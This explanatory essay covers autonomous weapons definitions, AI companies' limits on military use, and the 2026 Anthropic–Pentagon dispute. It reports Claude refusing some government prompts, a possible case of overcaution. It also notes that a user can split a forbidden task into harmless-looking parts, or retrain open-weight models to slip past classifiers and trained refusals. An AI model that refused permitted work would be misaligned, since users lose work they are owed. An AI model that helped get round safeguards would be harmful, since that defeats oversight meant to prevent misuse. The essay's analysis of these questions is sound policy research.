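# Can an international norm restrict autonomous weapons when militaries and AI companies refuse different things?

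## What are autonomous weapons, and what would a norm against them have to do?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles and the drones that hunt for radar transmitters. Cheap drones and better AI have since widened the range of targets militaries could leave to a machine. States have discussed limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 parties. In November 2026 those talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a new treaty.

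AI companies and their employees also disagree about supplying the software. Some refuse to help build weapons that choose their own targets, while others accept any military use that the law permits. A norm is a shared standard of what states should do, whether or not it is legally binding. A norm against autonomous weapons could rely on restraint by governments, suppliers, or both. But governments and suppliers do not always mean the same thing by "autonomous weapon", and they differ even more over "human control".

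### Two definitions

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. (The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Under this definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if someone is watching and can switch it off, as long as it can proceed without that person. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but an operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the Pentagon's sense.

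The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also explains that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it fires when the readings match a generalised "target profile". A weapon can work this way without AI. Because the sensor readings trigger the strike, the user cannot know beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

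The ICRC and the Pentagon differ most clearly over mines. The ICRC counts a mine as a crude autonomous weapon because it applies force to whatever sets off its sensor, while the Pentagon's directive excludes mines and cyber weapons. They may also disagree about some homing missiles. The Pentagon treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics and timing to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. The ICRC also excludes weapons that lock on to pre-defined targets, but its description arguably covers a missile that attacks whatever in its view fits a profile.

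Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC treats all autonomous weapons as forbidden. The Pentagon uses the label mainly to decide which projects need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, and would put limits on all the rest.

### Four examples

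A ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode is autonomous under both definitions. It detects an incoming object, classifies it and fires faster than a sailor could. The Department of Defense nonetheless exempts such guns from senior review when an operator supervises them, they protect a crewed vessel or a base from sudden or massed attack, and they shoot at objects, not people. A flat ban on autonomous weapons would remove a ship's last defence against missiles, and the ICRC does not ask for such a ban.

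Suppose a pilot picks out a truck on a screen, the drone loses its radio link, and onboard software steers it into the truck. Both definitions exclude this drone because a person chose the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators selected the final targets but the drones could correct their course after losing signal. Both definitions would cover the drone if the link failed before anyone had chosen a target and the drone went on to find one itself. A UN panel reported this kind of attack in Libya, where it said loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, attacked retreating forces in March 2020. Article 36, a British campaign group, quoted the panel's phrase for this capability, "fire, forget and find". The manufacturer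 disputes the account and says an operator carries out the Kargu-2's strikes. The two kinds of attack differ in software settings and orders, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

The central case is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target. Both definitions include it. Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them, has done this since the early 1990s. The evidence is less settled for newer weapons with broader targets. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but a few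 pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Some loitering munitions are also close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A brigade might launch a swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The Pentagon would presumably call that semi-autonomous. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the drones search the area for them one by one, it is no longer clear that anyone selected the targets. Just Security asks the Pentagon to settle cases of this kind.

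The last example, a language model that reads intelligence reports and ranks possible targets for an officer, falls under neither definition because the model applies no force and the officer decides whether to attack. The Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapons. Even within a weapon, it classes cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions, as long as the operator still makes the decision. The ICRC treats "decision support systems" as a separate subject.

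CSIS objects to a definition that covers only the munition. The think tank argues that the lethal decision now happens in software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, so a definition should cover that software too. This is a good argument about software that sends drones at targets with nobody deciding. It does not obviously apply to the ranked list, because the definition CSIS proposes still depends on whether a human operator intervenes. An officer who approves every item within seconds of its appearing adds very little, yet neither existing definition depends on how long the officer looks. An AI company can therefore refuse to power autonomous weapons and still supply targeting software without contradicting itself.

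### In the loop, on the loop, under control

Much of the public debate uses different terms, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) maps onto the Pentagon's categories. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only what a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it does so with nobody supervising.

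These phrases describe how a military uses a weapon, and more than one can apply to the same machine. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", since the drone can complete a mission alone. In 2023 the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though people commonly assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, before the 2023 revision, that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy.

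The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The US government has said that what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

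Nearly everyone accepts some version of the principle that humans must keep control over these weapons. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* report recorded broad agreement that this control must be "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective", but much less clarity on what type of control is needed and how much. Seventy states endorsed "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" in a 2022 joint statement.

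A commander might send twenty munitions over an inhabited district for six hours to attack any armoured vehicle they find. Once the weapon has passed its reviews, a Pentagon lawyer could say that the commander exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. The ICRC holds that a commander must assess in advance the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, and that this is possible only under strict constraints. A six-hour attack over an inhabited district would probably fail that test. *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, a website for military professionals, goes further and holds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. A sentence affirming human judgment is compatible with all three positions, so agreeing to it would not change whether the munitions are used.

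### Who refuses, and on what grounds

A state refuses when it declines to build, buy or use a weapon. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 states that have called for a pre-emptive ban. A company refuses when it withholds a product or sells it only on terms that exclude certain uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its AI in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. A worker refuses by turning down an assignment, protesting or quitting. A state can keep a weapon out of its own forces, but a company can cut off only one source of supply, and a worker mostly has to act through an employer, who may reassign the task.

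The reasons for a refusal matter as much as its scope, because they determine how long it lasts. One reason is that the technology is unreliable. It may mistake a tractor for a tank, or an enemy may fool it. A refusal based only on unreliability lapses as accuracy improves. Reliability may even become an argument for the weapons, since the US government has argued that automated target identification can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. But this may not happen quickly. The ICRC notes that hacking, spoofing and decoys make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, so good test results don't settle the objection.

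Another objection is that letting a machine decide to kill a person is wrong in itself, however good its aim, because the decision requires a moral agent who can answer for it, or because it is an affront to the dignity of the person killed. Better engineering cannot resolve this objection, so it is the most durable of the three. It is also the hardest basis for agreement with someone who does not share its moral premise, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

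The remaining ground is that using the weapons is unlawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take precautions. The ICRC argues that these rules presuppose human judgment in context. It considers the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult if not impossible to reconcile with them, since a fighter may surrender or fall wounded between activation and strike. It also links lawfulness to reliability, arguing that a weapon whose behaviour the user cannot understand or predict is indiscriminate by nature, and the law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

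A refusal based on the law covers only what the law prohibits, so a treaty could extend it immediately, and it covers less where governments read the existing rules permissively. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for every purpose the law permits, keeps this ground for refusal and gives up the other two. That leaves many uses open in the United States, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it annually.

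### How a norm could work

The most direct route is a treaty, though it binds only the states that join it. States agree to prohibit the weapon, write the ban into their military manuals and stop buying the weapon. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as an example. It considers that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was in wide use, such as the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the CCW protocol against blinding lasers.

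If enough governments and publics regard a weapon as disgraceful, the stigma can deter even states that never signed a treaty against it, because their allies object and their own officers stop asking for it. Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than gas shells because they are harder to recognise. Autonomy may be a setting on a drone that looks like every other drone.

Reciprocity means that each side holds back as long as its rivals do. The sides don't have to agree morally, but each must believe that the others are complying, and hidden software settings make that belief hard to sustain. Reciprocity also gives each side a reason to stop holding back if its rivals do. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior Pentagon officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors develop them.

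Finally, suppliers can withhold what the weapon needs. The effect depends on their replaceability, the degree to which another supplier can provide the same thing. The White House has set out to make suppliers highly replaceable. In its memorandum, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, to bring in advanced models from several vendors, and to adapt open-source AI or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.

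The test for all four routes is whether the norm changes what militaries field, not just what they say. The Pentagon's directive defines fielding as placing a weapon in operational use or making it available for such use, which excludes testing, exercises and experiments. Because one drone can run in several modes, the test has to cover the mode commanders authorise as well as the hardware militaries buy.

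Restraint shows that a norm is working only if a military could have fielded a weapon and had reason to want it. The ICRC finds that militaries today typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always under human supervision. This may reflect respect for the law, but it may equally reflect distrust of immature machines. Just Security traces at least part of the caution to technical limits, and that part will fade as the machines improve.

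New institutions are ambiguous evidence too. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain "unmanned capabilities" at scale, but an unmanned aircraft is not an autonomous weapon under either definition if a pilot on the ground chooses its targets. Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and those reports should provide clearer evidence.

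## Which military uses do American AI companies refuse, and what enforces the refusal?

According to the Arms Control Association, a January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A contract with that term overrides any stricter rules the supplier has set for its customers.

Pentagon officials told Axios for *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that the military cannot practically argue with a supplier over individual uses before or after an operation. They also hold that such decisions belong to the armed forces, not to executives in Silicon Valley. These are serious arguments, because voters can replace a government that misuses a weapon but not a company's board, and an officer who depends on a model in combat needs to know that it will keep working.

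### What the companies rule out

Anthropic rejected the clause, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026). OpenAI reached a deal the next day and published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had signed earlier that week without restrictions, according to reports cited in Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. Google reached a deal in late April, and The Next Web quoted its terms.

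On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies covering its classified networks, and by the afternoon it had added an eighth, Oracle (Breaking Defense, 2026). Its release, issued under the name War Department, lists the other seven as SpaceX (which Musk also runs), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and does not include Anthropic.

| Company | Stated limit on autonomous weapons | Terms for classified use | Source |
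|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | Rejected "any lawful use" | Amodei |
| OpenAI | No directing of autonomous weapons | "All lawful purposes", with a conditional limit on weapons | OpenAI |
| Google | No autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | "Any lawful government purpose", with a statement of what the system is not intended for | The Next Web |
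| xAI | None reported | "All lawful use" at any classification level | Axios |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | None in the Pentagon's announcement | "Lawful operational use" | War Department |

Anthropic refuses to let its models power fully autonomous weapons because, Amodei writes, today's most capable models are "simply not reliable enough" and the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He writes that even such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Had that research succeeded, it would have removed most of the company's stated reason for refusing. Anthropic's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance is more durable, because Amodei calls that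 use incompatible with democratic values and more capable AI makes such surveillance easier.

The refusal is also narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Amodei uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely". A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but arguably not fully autonomous by his. Anthropic also does not refuse to support targeting decisions that people make. It supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known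 to use Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic was therefore refusing a possible future use.

Google once refused much more. In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and could do so by editing a web page because no one else had signed it.

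The Next Web quotes Google's 2026 contract as saying that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control. The restriction expressly covers target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not mention. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and the contract does not define "appropriate". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and said that Google "can't veto usage". Google answered that it remains committed to the principle behind the restriction. According to ClearanceJobs, a Google spokesperson also told Reuters that offering the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support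 national security.

Companies also set limits by choosing which work to bid on. Google quietly left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. OpenAI had a small role in a bid for the Pentagon's drone software, turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. Axios reported that xAI was the only frontier lab submitting its own bid. These choices restrict what Google and OpenAI build more firmly than their contracts restrict the Pentagon's use of models it already has.

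### Six ways to enforce a limit

A contract prohibition gives the supplier a legal claim. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The Just Security article argues that a company has no practical way to audit compliance once the military has embedded its model in classified work, and that what counts as "lawful" may itself depend on classified interpretations. It is unclear how much Anthropic could see before the dispute. One source told Axios that the company could not see enough to be comfortable with every use of Claude, while another said that it could and was confident the Pentagon followed its rules. Claude reached the classified systems through Palantir, a defence software company, which put another company between Anthropic and the user.

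A usage policy is a supplier's rules for its customers. It has the same visibility problem, and the supplier can rewrite it for an important buyer. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon in everything except the two excluded uses. OpenAI criticises other labs for removing technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and it says its own deal has layers of protection that don't depend on the customer's good faith.

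The most important of those layers is cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs its models in data centres and does not install them on "edge devices", which are computers in the field such as a drone's processor. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That argument is good for a drone that must keep searching for targets after jamming cuts its radio link, but weaker where the link holds. A model in a data centre could then sort sensor feeds and assign targets over the network while much simpler software steers each drone to its target. CSIS had this kind of arrangement in mind when it proposed treating the software behind the drones as part of the weapon.

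OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses, so it doesn't have to wait for the Pentagon to report a violation. But a classifier screens the text of a request and may not detect how the answer is used. A request to rank twelve vehicles by threat can look the same whether the answer goes to an officer or straight to a launcher. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google's contract requires it to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks, which gives Google less control over this safeguard than OpenAI has.

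Staff with security clearances may catch what the filters miss, and OpenAI is placing engineers and safety researchers with the Pentagon for this purpose. But they cannot read everything, since more than 1.3 million people entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in five months. If cleared employees do spot a violation, secrecy rules limit what they can tell the public, or even colleagues without clearance.

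Finally, a developer can train the model itself to refuse. This safeguard stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a drone, but it is unpredictable. A source told Axios that the companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, or why. A user can break a forbidden task into parts that look harmless, and a developer can train a more permissive version for a particular customer. OpenAI says the models it gives the Pentagon have safety training. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't stop users from retraining it or running it without a classifier.

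The Pentagon has reason to dislike the last three safeguards even if it never intends a forbidden use, because a filter or a trained refusal may block a permitted request by mistake in the middle of an operation. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to stop companies from blocking AI that troops depend on and from materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks a request prevents a use, and updating the classifier is arguably a modification. OpenAI's contract, which predates the memorandum by three months, leaves the company "full discretion" over its safeguards. The contract and the memorandum are compatible only if the Pentagon knows about the blocks and accepts them.

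The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower than that reading, because it requires repeated conduct and allows waivers of up to a year. But a supplier that repeatedly disables uses it objects to would still fit the description.

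### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but its contract with the Pentagon makes that limit conditional. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the January 25, 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 and requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment.

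As worded, the limit applies only where another rule already requires human control. If no rule does, the Pentagon can have the model direct an autonomous weapon without violating the limit. The word "independently" may narrow the limit further, since a model arguably isn't acting independently when a hurried officer approves its proposals one after another.

The directive contains no general rule requiring human control. Commanders can meet its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding where, when and why to launch. It mentions operator control over the choice of targets only when it defines semi-autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's limit doesn't cover. The rules of engagement for a particular operation could require an operator to approve each strike, and the clause would then make breaking that rule a breach of contract, but the Pentagon writes those rules too.

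Critics therefore read the agreement as an "all lawful use" clause with examples attached. They also ask whether the company or the customer decides which uses are lawful.

OpenAI says that the contract, existing law, cloud-only deployment, its classifiers and its staff with security clearances together make it confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons. It claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. It also argues that a later, looser rule would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today".

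The published wording supports OpenAI on testing, because the sentence about testing gives the directive's date. The sentence on human control has no date, so a lawyer could argue that it follows whatever policy is in force. Even if OpenAI is right about both sentences, the contract preserves the 2023 rules, which do not require a person to approve each attack. The company's red line therefore depends mainly on its technical control over the models.

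### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. It sets conditions for approving a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The Department of Defense wants evidence from testing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

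At the first of the two senior reviews, before development, officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. At the second, before fielding, they look for test results, trained operators, a full legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it doesn't behave as intended. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially, so replacing one AI model with another could trigger one. But the deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review in cases of urgent military need.

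The Pentagon and Anthropic thus both use reliability as a test. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and says explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. In an example from Axios, officials might have to weigh an AI model's ability to help a weapon destroy a dangerous drone swarm almost instantly against a small chance that the weapon also fires on a civilian flight. The directive leaves Pentagon officials to decide whether to accept that risk, while the terms Anthropic wanted would also have let the supplier refuse. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the officials are.

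Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement, and CSIS replied that he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons covers those that attack without further action by an operator. If the written policy matched the official's account, OpenAI's clause would rule out a great deal.

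### The 2026 revision

President Trump signed the memorandum ordering a new version on June 5, 2026, and its 90-day deadline passed on September 3. The White House's instructions could conflict. The update has to account for rapidly evolving AI and ensure "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command, but it also has to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The result could be clearer rules on who authorises an attack, or fewer reviews and shorter tests.

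In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he wanted answers by June 26. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible, since commanders don't want weapons that hit their own troops, but it only gives us reason to expect good testing, not a human decision before each strike.

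In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that the deadline for revising the directive was that week. No revised directive was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. The memorandum also calls for annual reviews, so the rules could change again soon after any new version appears.

Suppose OpenAI's model, running in a data centre, assigns targets to a drone swarm over a working radio link. The 2023 directive would require testing and, unless the swarm was exempt, senior approval, but it would not require anyone to approve each target. If a new version of the directive required an operator to approve every strike on people, OpenAI's clause would bar the model from directing those strikes alone, and the company would gain a limit it had not negotiated. If the new version instead dropped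 senior approval and shortened the tests, OpenAI could insist that its contract still required testing to the 2023 standard. It would have to make that claim against its own customer, about a classified system, relying on a directive the customer had replaced.

The Pentagon can make either change without a vote in Congress, although pending bills would put some of the testing rules into law. The meaning of Google's wording could also change, because what the Pentagon regards as "appropriate" oversight may change when its policy does. Anthropic's exclusion did not refer to Pentagon policy, so a new directive could not have altered it, but Anthropic could have lifted it whenever it judged its models reliable enough.

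## Can the US government punish or override a company's refusal?

The US government can stop buying from a company that rejects its terms. Neither court that ruled on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon questioned this, but they disagreed about whether the government can also exclude the company as a security risk. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. About four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic under a different law.

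### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute in detail, mostly from facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits were in place when a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

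The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order in a memorandum on January 9, 2026, promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Over the winter, Amodei traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the talks failed.

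Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier's products from defence systems on security grounds.

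Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and allowed six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that last order.

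Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office cut off Claude or gave orders to do so. Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, while the appeals court dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly given an American company this designation.

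### The legal tools

The Defense Production Act was the only tool Hegseth threatened to use that would have overridden the refusal. The 1950 act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of their other business. It is unclear whether the act reaches as far as Hegseth suggested, because making a factory fill an army order first is different from making a developer sell on terms it has never offered, or retrain a model that declines certain tasks. Hegseth did not invoke the act, so neither court had to decide how far it reaches.

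Lin thought the threat undermined the Pentagon's case, because a company that is essential to national security is hardly a danger to it. This is good evidence about motive, but a company can be both essential and a danger, because a military that depends heavily on one supplier has more to fear if that supplier proves unreliable.

Hegseth instead used two laws on supply chains. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered.

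The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the D.C. Circuit describes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Like the older law, it requires a finding that less intrusive measures would not be enough. But it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

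Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in California. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

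### The California ruling

In her final ruling of August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her finding depended largely on the government's motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the same posts that announced the penalties. The Pentagon's entire official rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern about the company.

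The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon would have reacted the same way to a silent refusal. Lin rejected this, partly because the government had said elsewhere that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took that statement as a concession that signing the contract would not have saved the company. She seems to have read too much into it, since the Pentagon might never have feared secret changes if Anthropic had signed.

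Lin's reasoning about the technology was stronger. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the prompts. (That it cannot see the prompts supports the source who told Axios that the company saw too little of how the military used Claude.) Any change requires a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves before deployment. The government's lawyers then relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But many vendors could try that, and the only difference with Anthropic was the Pentagon's claim that it no longer trusted the company.

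Lin also held that the older statute targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the law. It did not discuss less intrusive measures in its letters to Congress, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the penalties took effect, which violated its right to due process. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude by ordinary means. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

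### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Both judges had questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

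The D.C. Circuit based this mainly on the product. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and treated them as much less serious. In one, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The government identified nothing Anthropic did to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

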